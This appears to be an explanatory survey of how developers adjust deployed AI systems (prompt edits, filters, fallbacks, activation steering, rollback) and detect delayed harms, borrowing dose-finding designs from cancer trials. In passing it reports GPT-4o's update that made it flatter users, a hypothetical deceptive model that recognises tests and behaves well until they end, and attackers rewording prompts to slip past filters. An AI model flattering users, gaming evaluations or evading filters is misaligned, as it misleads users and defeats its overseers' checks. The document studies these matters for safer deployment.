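# Adjusting AI systems after release and detecting delayed harms

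## How deployed AI systems are changed, and why some harms appear late

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Its responses depend largely on its parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude combine a model with written instructions, filters and other software. The developer can change any of these parts, including the model, while people are using the product. An intervention is any such change made to alter the system's behaviour or limit harm. Its dose is its strength, and its side effects are any changes it causes in behaviour that the developer did not mean to alter.

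*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of ways to correct AI systems after release, adapted from incident-response practice in cybersecurity. It sorts them into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can call the model, restrictions on the model's features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. All of these depend on the developer still controlling access. If a company has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, the copies run on machines it does not control, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that the restrictions are then largely unenforceable.

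### The means of changing a model

Their catalogue mostly concerns who may use a model and for what. Developers can also change how the model behaves for the people who keep using it. The main means of doing either run, very roughly, from the quickest to reverse to the slowest:

| Intervention | What it alters | Dose | When it takes effect | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation | Wording and strictness of the instructions | As soon as the new text is live | Restore the old text |
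| Classifier (filter) | Which requests and answers get through | Threshold for blocking | At once for a new threshold, weeks for a retrained classifier | Restore the old threshold or classifier |
| Fallback | Which model answers a flagged request | Share of requests redirected, and how much weaker the second model is | At once | Stop redirecting |
| Activation steering | The model's internal activity as it runs | Multiplier on the steering vector | At the next request | Set the multiplier to zero |
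| Fine-tuning | The parameters | Amount and mix of training data, weight of each reward | After training and testing | Return to a saved copy |
| Rollback | Which version of the model people get | How far back, and for how many users | About a day in one large case | Repair the newer version and release it again |
| Withdrawal | Whether people can use the model at all | Share of users or functions cut off | Within hours | Restore access once the cause is gone |

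Editing a system prompt requires no training, because the model processes the instructions together with the user's words, so it is usually the first fix. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began a full rollback on Monday that took around 24 hours.

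The strength of a prompt change has no natural unit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from the company's programming tool. On April 16, 2026, the company added a prompt line that capped the model's final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more, and its remarks between steps at 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20. The cap set a precise limit on length, but the harm was to code quality.

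A classifier is a smaller automated system that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold the developer sets. A stricter threshold stops more of the dangerous requests, but also more of the harmless ones (false positives). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably benign but that the company chooses to block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills, than for any earlier launch.

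Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Retraining the classifier can reduce both, but it is slow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks spent rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data from them and checking that the retrained version still caught dangerous material. In the company's tests, the retrained version reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

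Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, known as a fallback, makes false positives less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering whatever the classifiers flagged, and reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An average like that can hide large differences between users. At launch the classifiers caught almost all biology queries, so a biologist would have encountered the fallback constantly, while a programmer might never have seen it.

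Activation steering alters a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. To build a steering vector, a researcher runs one set of prompts that shows a trait and another that shows its absence or opposite, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, v, is a direction that roughly represents the trait. While the model runs, software replaces the activations h with h + αv. The multiplier α sets how strongly the model is steered, and a negative value steers it away from the trait. These methods don't change the model's parameters (*FaithSteer-BENCH*, 2026), so setting α to zero restores the original model.

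The same steering strength α can change activations by very different proportions, because activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so 0.3 means a push 30% as long as the activation in any layer or model.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens as the steering multiplier α rises. It proves that, in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that tokens unrelated to the target trait peak earlier than related ones. Tests on eleven real language models supported the theory. There is therefore a middle range of α in which the trait appears and the text has not yet collapsed into a few repeated tokens. This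 range resembles the therapeutic window in medicine, the range of doses strong enough to work but too weak to do unacceptable damage. The peak shifts with the context, however, so a value of α that suits one prompt may be wrong for the next.

Steering has moved beyond the laboratory. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's launch documentation for Fable 5, which listed steering vectors among the methods the company would use to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Users would not have been able to see when this happened. Willison also reported that, after an outcry, the company promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 instead. People who do not know that an intervention has affected their answers are poorly placed to report its side effects.

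Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected data or rewards, changes the model's parameters. Its effect depends on several factors that interact. In reinforcement learning, where training makes highly rated responses more likely, OpenAI says that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape the final behaviour. Developers have no setting that reduces the change afterwards, because it is spread through the parameters along with everything else the training did. The practical remedy is to restore a saved copy of the earlier model, which also discards the update's improvements.

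Withdrawing a model is the least targeted way to change a deployed system, and it sometimes affects more people than anyone intended. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutting models down also conflicts with researchers' need for stable, unchanging models to repeat each other's experiments.

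### Calibration

Calibration here means choosing a dose by weighing its benefit against its side effects. To do this, a developer needs at least two dose-response curves, each showing how an outcome changes as the dose rises. One covers the behaviour to be changed, and another covers anything the dose might harm.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and uses a filter to block the dangerous ones. At a lenient threshold, the filter stops 90 of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, about 10,000. At a strict threshold, it stops 99 of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. The strict threshold therefore blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests a day to prevent nine more dangerous answers, or roughly 4,400 for each. Many people would accept that tradeoff to block working instructions for a biological weapon, but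 it would be absurd if the danger were a rude joke. Measurement can establish the size of the tradeoff, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

No agreed protocol exists for making that decision or for gathering the figures behind it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that researchers have proposed many ways to choose a steering direction but understand much less about how far to push. Side effects get even less attention. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that researchers typically check for them only after steering, using a few hand-picked measures. This is risky because the same paper found widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three models. These effects were often asymmetric, so strengthening one trait could raise a second while strengthening the second lowered the first. There is also no settled way to monitor a system after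 release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) record a lack of trusted standards for this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

Even a careful calibration can weigh only the side effects that have shown up by the time someone chooses the dose.

### Why harm can take time to show

A delayed harm is one that becomes visible only some time after exposure begins or after a developer makes a change. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a false medical instruction that a patient might act on within seconds with labour displacement that builds up over years. Harms can be slow in several different ways, and a method that detects one kind of late harm can be useless for another.

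Some harms build up through a user's repeated exposure to a system. For example, a retired man might talk to a chatbot every evening and, after four months, stop telephoning his sister. A reviewer would pass any one of the conversations, because each is kind and accurate. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call such outcomes longitudinal effects, meaning impacts that grow or appear only as the interaction continues. Their example is a user who raises signs of poor mental health ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but across ten weekly sessions it may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

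Researchers studying this kind of harm have to follow the same people over time. They also need a comparison group, because people become lonelier or less lonely for reasons unrelated to software. Researchers can only detect harms that appear within the follow-up window, the period during which they record outcomes. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks, so none of them would have detected the harm to the man in the example.

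Harms can also appear late because they are rare. Suppose a model, from its first day, gives a dangerous answer about mixing two medicines once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations before release has about a 90% chance of seeing no such answer. At a million conversations a day, the model will give about ten such answers daily. The harm is late only because enough conversations have to take place before anyone notices a pattern, not because it builds up over time. Doubling the number of users halves the expected wait for the first case, but it would not speed up a harm that takes four months to develop in each person.

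A trial that follows a few hundred people closely is unlikely to detect rare harms. Finding them takes incident reports and monitoring across a very large population. Reports alone give a count but not a rate, since fifty cases could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. Chen and colleagues therefore call for measuring the whole population of users as well as counting incidents.

Sometimes the behaviour is common enough, but only under conditions that the tests did not include. For example, a developer might test a scheduling assistant in sessions of up to an hour, while users leave a session open on Friday and return to it on Monday. The assistant then treats last week's cancelled meetings as live. Repeating the old tests a hundred times would not reveal the fault, because it never occurs in sessions that short. In March 2026, a real bug of this kind made Anthropic's Claude Code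 forgetful, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it after starting to look. The useful evidence in such cases is a record of how people use the system, detailed enough for engineers to recreate the conditions.

Some of the conditions missing from tests are harder to recreate than an idle session. O'Brien and colleagues mention unforeseen interactions with other systems and organisations. They also say a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. If so, a test the model can recognise would provide no evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

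Other harms go unnoticed because nobody measures what they affect. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to answer tenants' repair requests, and finds that response times improve and repeat complaints drop. Part of the drop comes from tenants with poor English who found the exchanges baffling and gave up, so the data the agency has collected since the first day suggest success. OpenAI was in a similar position with its GPT-4o update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and none of the company's release evaluations tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

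More users and longer follow-up would only give the agency more favorable results. Someone first has to find out what to measure, by interviewing tenants, reading complaints that fit no existing category, or asking people who never chose to deal with the system. Once a measure exists, the harm can be detected quickly, because old records may already contain evidence of it.

Real cases can combine these causes. For example, a breakdown after months of intense chatbot use would be both cumulative and rare. A one-day test would be too short to detect it, and a trial of three hundred people would be too small. It would also be easy to miss in incident reports that record the last conversation but not the months before it. By then, a rollback would have limited value, because it could restore the earlier model within a day or so but could not undo the harm the user had already suffered.

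## Dose-finding in medicine and how far it applies to AI

AI developers have no agreed protocol for setting the strength of an intervention, but cancer researchers have used written protocols for setting doses since the 1970s. People usually first receive a new cancer drug in a phase I trial, a small study to find a dose for later research. Before the trial, investigators define a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to count against the dose. They then look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen proportion of patients would have such a reaction. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) says that investigators often set this proportion between 20 and 35%. Patients with advanced cancer and few alternatives may accept a risk that high, but hardly any chatbot users would.

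### The 3+3 design

The most common rule in phase I trials has long been 3+3, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. The investigators fix a rising series of doses and treat three patients at the lowest. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one has a dose-limiting toxicity, the investigators treat three more patients at the same dose and go higher only if all three are unaffected. If two or three of the first three patients have one, the trial stops. When the trial stops, the investigators declare the next lower dose the maximum tolerated dose.

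These rules determine how likely the trial is to go past any given dose. Let p be the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at that dose, and suppose that patients react independently. The trial can escalate in two ways. Either all three of the first patients are unaffected, which has probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one is affected and the next three are not. The chance of exactly one in three is 3p(1 − p)², because any of the three could be the one, and the chance that the next three are all unaffected is (1 − p)³. Adding the two routes gives:

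chance of escalating = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

At p = 0.1, the chance of escalating is 0.729 + 0.177, or about 91%. It falls to 49% at p = 0.3 and 17% at p = 0.5. *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, a 3+3 trial in thyroid cancer, gives figures that agree with the formula. It gives a chance of escalating of more than 95% when the true rate is 5% and less than 5% when the true rate is 70%.

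A dose that seriously harms half of all patients therefore has about a one in six chance of passing. The errors also add up over a trial. Suppose a drug has five possible doses with the true risks below, and the investigators want to find the one with a 30% risk.

| Dose | True risk | Chance of escalating past it, once reached | Chance that the trial ends by choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% | 9% |
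| 2 | 10% | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 26% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 5% |

(In the remaining 3% of trials, even the lowest dose fails.) The trial selects the dose the investigators wanted only about a quarter of the time, and is more likely to select the one below it. This happens because the procedure doesn't take the investigators' target risk as an input. Its rules instead imply a target, which *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* puts at roughly 17 to 26%. Wheeler and colleagues also object that each decision uses only the results at the current dose.

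### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, proposed choosing a target risk at the start and giving each new patient the dose whose estimated risk is currently closest to it. They argued that the full shape of the dose-toxicity curve matters little in these trials, so investigators should concentrate patients at doses near the target.

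The method begins with a guess at the risk of each dose, called the skeleton, which the investigators base on animal studies, earlier trials or clinical experience. A formula then links all the doses, so that evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest. In a common version, the risk at dose i is dᵢ raised to the power exp(β), where dᵢ is the skeleton's risk and β is one unknown number. The skeleton's risks are exactly right if β is zero, too high if β is positive and too low if β is negative. The investigators start with a prior, a spread of plausible values for β, and after each result they use Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the values that predicted it best.

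As a simplified example, suppose that the target is 30%, the skeleton for five doses is 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50%, and exp(β) can only be 2, 1 or ½. These values give risks of 4, 20 and 45% at dose 3, and 12, 35 and 59% at dose 4. The investigators consider the three values equally likely, so their average estimate is 23% for dose 3 and 35% for dose 4.

The investigators treat three patients at dose 3, and one has a dose-limiting toxicity. The probability of that result is proportional to p(1 − p)², which is 0.037 on the safest curve, 0.128 on the middle one and 0.137 on the most dangerous. Dividing each number by their sum gives the new weights: 12%, 42% and 45%. The average estimate rises to 29% for dose 3 and to 43% for dose 4, which no one has taken yet, so the next patients stay at dose 3. If all three patients had been unaffected, the estimate for dose 4 would have dropped to 25%, and the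 next patients would have received dose 4.

Real trials use a continuous range of β, and the investigators keep the right to overrule the calculation, as they did in a leukaemia drug trial described by Wheeler and colleagues. The trial had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day, and a target toxicity risk of 33%. After three patients took the lowest dose without a toxicity, the calculated next dose was the highest. The investigators weren't comfortable with that and gave the next three patients 3 mg instead. One of them had a toxicity, and the trial moved on to 5 mg, where four of twelve patients had one. It stopped after 18 patients, with 5 mg as the chosen dose and an estimated risk of 36%.

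The jump to the top dose happened because three good results at the lowest dose had shifted the whole assumed curve. Many trials now forbid skipping an untested dose. Some also start below the dose indicated by the skeleton, or never raise the dose immediately after a toxicity. Before enrolling anyone, statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times on invented curves, including improbable ones, to check how often it would find the right dose and how many people it would harm.

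Wheeler and colleagues report that the continual reassessment method is more likely than 3+3 to find the right dose and treats more patients near it. Yet researchers were slow to adopt it. Only 92 of 1,712 phase I trials published between 2008 and 2014 used any design based on a statistical model. Some clinicians wrongly feared that they couldn't override the method, and many teams had no statistician who knew how to set it up.

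Even with a better design, people must still judge what counts as harm. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, the eleventh patient had the first dose-limiting toxicity, a case of severe weakness. The safety committee later reclassified it as not dose-limiting because it had resolved the same day, and the next patient received a higher dose than anyone before. After 37 patients, three of whom had toxicities that still counted as dose-limiting, the estimated risk at the chosen dose was 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 44%.

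### Toxicities that appear late

The standard method requires each patient to complete follow-up before the next dose decision. That is feasible if toxicities appear within three weeks, but radiotherapy can cause damage six months or more after treatment. Leaving out patients still in follow-up would overstate the toxicity rate, because a patient with a toxicity counts on the day it happens, while a patient without one counts only when follow-up ends.

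Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, account for late toxicities by giving partial weight to patients who are still being followed. In the usual version of their time-to-event method, a patient followed for time t of a window T without a toxicity gets the weight w = t/T. A patient who has had a toxicity gets full weight at once. If the modelled risk at a dose is 30%, a patient who finishes the window without a toxicity contributes a factor of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the likelihood. A patient who is halfway through without one contributes 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, which is weaker evidence that the dose is safe.

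The same arithmetic works for a chatbot. Suppose a developer makes its model warmer, gives the new version to 1,000 people, and wants to know how many will withdraw from their friends within a year because of it. After 4 of the 52 weeks, nobody has. Each user counts as 4/52 of a complete observation, so the 1,000 users count as about 77 fully observed users. If the risk is the same every week, seeing no cases rules out a yearly risk above about 4% with 95% confidence.

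However, if it takes at least 20 weeks for anyone to withdraw, the result rules out nothing. The yearly risk could be 10%, and all 1,000 people would still look well in week 4. Adding users makes the error worse, because with 10,000 people the same calculation would appear to rule out any yearly risk above 0.4%, although no one has yet used the model long enough to be harmed.

The weights can follow a different assumption about when harm occurs. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, describe a lung cancer trial of the drug olaparib with a one-year observation window. The investigators expected about half the toxicities in the first three months, so they gave that period half the weight. On that schedule, the 1,000 chatbot users would count as about 154. If the developer instead expected only a tenth of the harm in the first six months,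 they would count as about 15. The developer cannot tell from the first four weeks of data which figure is right.

Medical researchers have not fully settled how to account for delayed toxicities in their own trials. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reviewed 61 trials that used the time-to-event method. Thirty-three assumed that the risk was constant throughout the observation window, and 35 did not report when the toxicities occurred, which readers would need to know to check that assumption. *Practical modifications to the time to event continual reassessment method* warns that the method raises doses too aggressively when patients enrol quickly and toxicities appear late.

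One safeguard is to wait before raising the dose. In CHARIOT, an oesophageal cancer trial with a 24-week observation window, the investigators followed the first three patients for the full 24 weeks before allowing any increase. Van Werkhoven and colleagues also suggest calculating the next dose twice, first assuming that every unfinished patient will have a toxicity and then assuming that none will. If both calculations give the same dose, the trial doesn't need to pause. This works with four unfinished patients, but with a thousand users, assuming that all of them will be harmed would always predict a disaster, so a developer would need a narrower range of assumptions.

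### From the highest tolerable dose to a comparison of doses

All these designs aim to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, has since advised against that goal for many cancer drugs. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that the goal suited older chemotherapy, which kills many kinds of dividing cells. Higher doses usually worked better, and patients with no good alternative accepted severe side effects for a short time.

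Newer drugs often act on one molecular pathway. Their benefit may level off well below the maximum tolerated dose, and patients may take them for years. In those cases, a trial that counts only severe reactions in the first month misses important effects. For example, mild diarrhoea every day for a year can make someone stop taking a drug that was working.

Sotorasib, a lung cancer pill made by Amgen, became the standard example. Its first trial tested 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg a day. According to *Drugging KRAS*, no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at any of these doses, and the investigators chose the highest for further testing. The trial had run out of doses to test before finding a maximum tolerated dose. The FDA granted accelerated approval at 960 mg on May 28, 2021 (Nakajima, Drezner and colleagues, 2022, *FDA Approval Summary*), but told Amgen to compare that dose with a lower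 one afterwards. *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* gives the reasons: lower doses had shown signs of working, 960 mg meant taking eight pills a day, and the body absorbed so little of the extra drug that 180 mg and 960 mg led to comparable levels in the blood.

The comparison comes from *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily in patients*, in which Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues randomly assigned 209 patients to one of two doses. The table combines their results with figures from *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* for severe side effects and stopping treatment.

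| Outcome | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank enough to count as a response | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Diarrhoea | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Severe side effects | 35.6% | 19.3% |
| Stopped treatment because of side effects | 12.5% | 9.6% |

Four times the dose produced only 1.3 times the exposure in the blood. The trial was too small for a formal test of which dose was better. Calculated roughly from the published percentages, the response rate was 8 percentage points higher at the higher dose (95% interval about −4 to 20), and the rate of severe side effects was 16 points higher (about 4 to 28). The evidence for extra harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for extra benefit, although a few side effects, such as one sign of liver strain, were slightly more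 common at the low dose.

Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA considered the dose comparison complete and would keep the dose of sotorasib at 960 mg, but had refused full approval and required another study by February 2028. By the time of that announcement, more than 15,000 patients had received the drug. Ratain (2025), in *Reducing Drug Toxicity and Costs Through Off-Label Dosing*, still counts sotorasib among the drugs approved at doses that look excessive. Readers can defend the 960 mg dose if they give most weight to tumour response, or reject it if they give most weight to severe side effects.

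The FDA started a reform programme, *Project Optimus*, the same year it approved sotorasib. In non-binding guidance from 2024, it asks companies to compare several doses before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. The trial need not be large enough to prove one dose superior. Companies should record how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment, as well as how many have severe reactions. The FDA argues that waiting until after approval exposes many people to a poorly chosen dose and makes the comparison harder to finish. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that the share of early cancer trial protocols with formal plans for optimizing the dose rose from under 20% in 2021 to a majority by 2024.

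### How far the analogy holds

The FDA's change of aim applies to AI better than the older trial designs do. A developer who tightens a filter as far as users will tolerate has found something like a maximum tolerated dose, but a looser filter might have stopped nearly as many dangerous answers. To find out, the developer has to compare several thresholds and record how many dangerous answers each one stops and how well users tolerate it. The FDA's measures of tolerability also have counterparts in AI, such as the share of people who switch a feature off, work around it or cancel their subscription.

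Stopping rules also transfer easily. The FDA wants a trial's protocol to specify in advance what rate of toxicity will pause the trial or end the use of one of its doses. Before a launch, an AI developer could similarly commit to restoring the old filter threshold if the new one flags more than 2% of harmless requests two days in a row. That limit might be wrong, but the developer would have chosen it before having a launch to defend.

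Doses of an AI intervention lack common units, but this doesn't rule out using dose-finding methods from medicine. A milligram is the same amount in any hospital, whereas a steering multiplier of 4 may be negligible in one model and ruinous in another. However, the continual reassessment method replaces each dose in milligrams with a label calculated from the skeleton, and Wheeler and colleagues say that the drug's actual dose scale does not matter. Even in medicine, milligrams can be a poor guide to how much of a drug reaches the blood, as with sotorasib.

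The method requires doses that can be ordered so that risk rises from each to the next. Filter thresholds usually meet this condition for false positives, but alternative wordings of a system prompt don't, and neither do training mixtures that differ in several ingredients. A developer can still compare a few of these versions directly, but can infer little about the others from a result for one. A dose that worked in one model is at most a first guess for the dose in the next.

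The rates of harm also differ by orders of magnitude. Phase I designs work with a handful of patients because they are meant to detect harms that affect a fifth or a third of them. If an AI update seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a 3+3 trial would pass it 99.999% of the time. Developers can borrow the practice of exposing a small group before a larger one, but the first group has to be large enough to reveal the harm they are worried about.

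### Staged rollout as dose escalation

A phase I trial enrols patients over months, but a software update can reach everyone in a day. This difference matters most for late harms. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the speed of enrolment relative to the follow-up window as a factor in whether a trial needs a design for late toxicity. A chatbot update with a million users on its first day and a one-year window has far faster enrolment, relative to that window, than any cancer trial.

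The usual response is to release the update in stages, where the developer gives it to perhaps 1% of users, checks the results, and then expands to 10% and finally to everyone. Suppose a service has ten million users and an update causes a severe reaction in one user in 20,000 within a week. Releasing it to everyone would produce about 500 cases. A first stage of 1% would produce about five, which is probably enough to notice if somebody is looking for them. A first stage of 0.1% would expose fewer users but would have a 61% chance of producing no cases.

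A staged rollout resembles dose escalation, except that only the number of users rises. Later patients in a drug trial get a stronger dose, whereas every user who gets the update gets it at full strength. The stages limit how many people a bad update harms, but the developer can't learn from them whether a milder version would have been better. To find out, the developer would have to divide the first 1% of users at random among several strengths and keep a similar group on the old version. Random assignment matters because volunteers for early access are often enthusiasts, who may like almost any change and use the product in unusual ways.

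Staging a rollout protects against late harms only to the extent that the first group gets the update earlier than everyone else. If a harm takes 20 weeks to develop and the rollout goes from 1% of users to everyone in two weeks, the developer will see the first cases only about two weeks before they begin to appear among other users. Waiting 20 weeks before expanding the rollout would give real protection, but it would also delay any improvement by five months, including fixes for harms that the old version is causing now. A developer who won't wait can still leave a random 1% of users on the old version for a year. Everyone else would be exposed to the harm, but the developer could compare the two groups to show that the update caused it.

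Nor does staging help with harms that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update missed.

### Attackers, new versions and cheap experiments

People try to defeat a model's filters, whereas nobody in a drug trial is trying to make the drug fail, even though tumours can become resistant to it. A filter threshold may stop 99% of attacks in March, and in April someone may post a rewording that gets past it almost every time. The risk at a threshold can therefore change, while the 3+3 formula assumes a fixed risk p at each dose. The formula also assumes that patients are independent, but one attacker's success makes the next one's more likely. A staged rollout is a weak defence against such attacks, since a random 1% of users may include no skilled attacker, or one who uses the early stage for practice. The developer can hire people to attack the filter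 before release and keep testing it afterwards, because a dose-response curve measured at one time may not hold later.

Another problem is that a developer may replace a model before follow-up on it ends. The olaparib trial had a similar problem when patients stopped taking their full dose. If a patient received less than 80% of the planned drug and had no toxicity, the investigators counted follow-up only until the last day of full treatment. If a toxicity did occur, even months later, it counted in full. The same rule would suit a user who moves to a new model in week 16 of a 52-week study. That user would count as 16/52 of an observation if no harm occurs, and as a whole observation if it does. But if the developer moves everyone in week 16, a million unharmed users would count as about 308,000 complete observations, even though nobody used the old version long enough to reveal a harm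 that takes six months of use to develop. Researchers could instead follow people across versions and study the effect of the changing product, but they would then struggle to tell which version was responsible.

Laboratory experiments on AI are much easier than drug trials. A researcher can run the same thousand prompts through a model at twenty steering strengths, so each prompt serves as its own control, and excessive steering harms no one. Designs such as 3+3 and the continual reassessment method, which find a dose using few patients, are pointless there because the researcher can measure the whole curve. They become useful when the outcome is something that happens to a person over months. Researchers can't observe such an outcome directly in the laboratory, and predicting it from a quickly measured surrogate requires evidence that the two are linked.

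Laboratory experiments can still help in planning trials with people, as animal studies do in medicine. They can rule out doses that clearly break the model and suggest where a trial might begin, preferably well below the limit found in the laboratory. The rViscumin trial started at 10 nanograms per kilogram, which was 1% of the maximum tolerated dose in dogs. The dose eventually chosen for people was 5,600 nanograms per kilogram, more than five times what the dogs had tolerated. The animal estimate was therefore far too low, which is the safer direction for an error.

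## Laboratory experiments on steering and fine-tuning

Activation steering suits laboratory experiments on dose because its strength is a single number, written λ here instead of α:

h' = h + λv

As before, h is a layer's activations and v is the steering vector for a trait. The effect of a given λ depends on the original size of h and on how later layers process the change, neither of which the equation specifies.

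### One strength in different models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues found in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) that a fixed λ can have almost no effect in one model and a large effect in another. They built steering vectors for seventeen broad disease groups, such as circulatory and respiratory conditions, from hospital discharge notes labelled by professional coders. They also measured the natural contrast between the groups, which is how far a model's activations typically shift when a note concerns one group rather than the others. At the layers they steered, this contrast was 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. Steering with a vector of length 10 therefore shifts activations by 55% of the natural contrast in the first model and 1.5% in the second.

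When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave Gemma a dose that had worked in Qwen, 13 of its 1,624 diagnoses changed, compared with 12 for a random push of the same size. The model had hardly been steered, but anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that steering doesn't help Gemma. At 55% of the natural contrast, 118 diagnoses changed and the share naming the right disease group rose by 1.2 percentage points, although this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers recommend setting the dose as a fraction of the natural contrast and always reporting how many outputs changed. Reporting the changes helps readers distinguish steering that doesn't help from a dose too weak to have an effect.

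The useful range varies even among related models. In a simpler test, three Qwen models had to pick the right disease group from a list. The table shows, in percentage points, how steering each model at its chosen layer changed the probability it gave to the correct answer.

| λ | Qwen3-8B-Base | II-Medical-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.6 | +0.1 | not tested |
| 10 | +1.7 | not tested | +0.9 |
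| 30 | +3.8 | +3.0 | −5.3 |
| 100 | +0.3 | +7.3 | −35.3 |

A steering strength of 30 worked best for the first model but was harmful for the third. The third model sends each token through only a few of its many parts, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues suspect that steering easily disrupts this routing.

The paper describes the dose-response curve as an inverted U, rising and then falling, on every model tested. Its results support this for some of the Qwen models, but all six Gemma models did best at a strength of 100, the highest tried. Their curves may well fall at higher strengths, since 100 may have been a small dose given how large Gemma's activations are.

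The effect of steering depends on the layer as well as the strength, so a description of the dose should include both. In Qwen3-8B-Base, going from the weakest to the strongest steering changed the probability of the right answer by 28 percentage points at some layers but by only 2 at others, even though the disease group was just as easy to read from the activations there.

There is no agreed way to measure relative doses either. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares the push with the length of the whole activation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare it with the distance between concepts. The two measures can give very different results. If two concepts are close together but the activations are very large, a push of 5% of the activation's length could be several times the distance between the concepts.

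### Setting a dose by its result

A relative dose still describes the strength of the intervention, not the resulting behavior. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the desired result instead. A researcher asks for an average sycophancy of, say, 60 on a 100-point scale, and the method looks up the setting that should produce it.

Their steering tool is a small trained network rather than a fixed vector. It changes an activation h in three steps, adding (T/3)v each time. Before each step, it recalculates v from the current activation and a written description of the trait. T, which they call flow time, controls how much steering is applied. They trained a separate network for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using responses that showed seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, rudeness, humour and apathy. The responses were not labelled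 with target strengths, so T was not yet linked to a score.

Jin and colleagues established that link through calibration. They had twenty questions for each trait and kept ten of them for testing. With the other ten, they tried 13 values of T from 0 to 3 and drew ten answers per question at each value. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. Each point on the resulting curve averages 100 answers.

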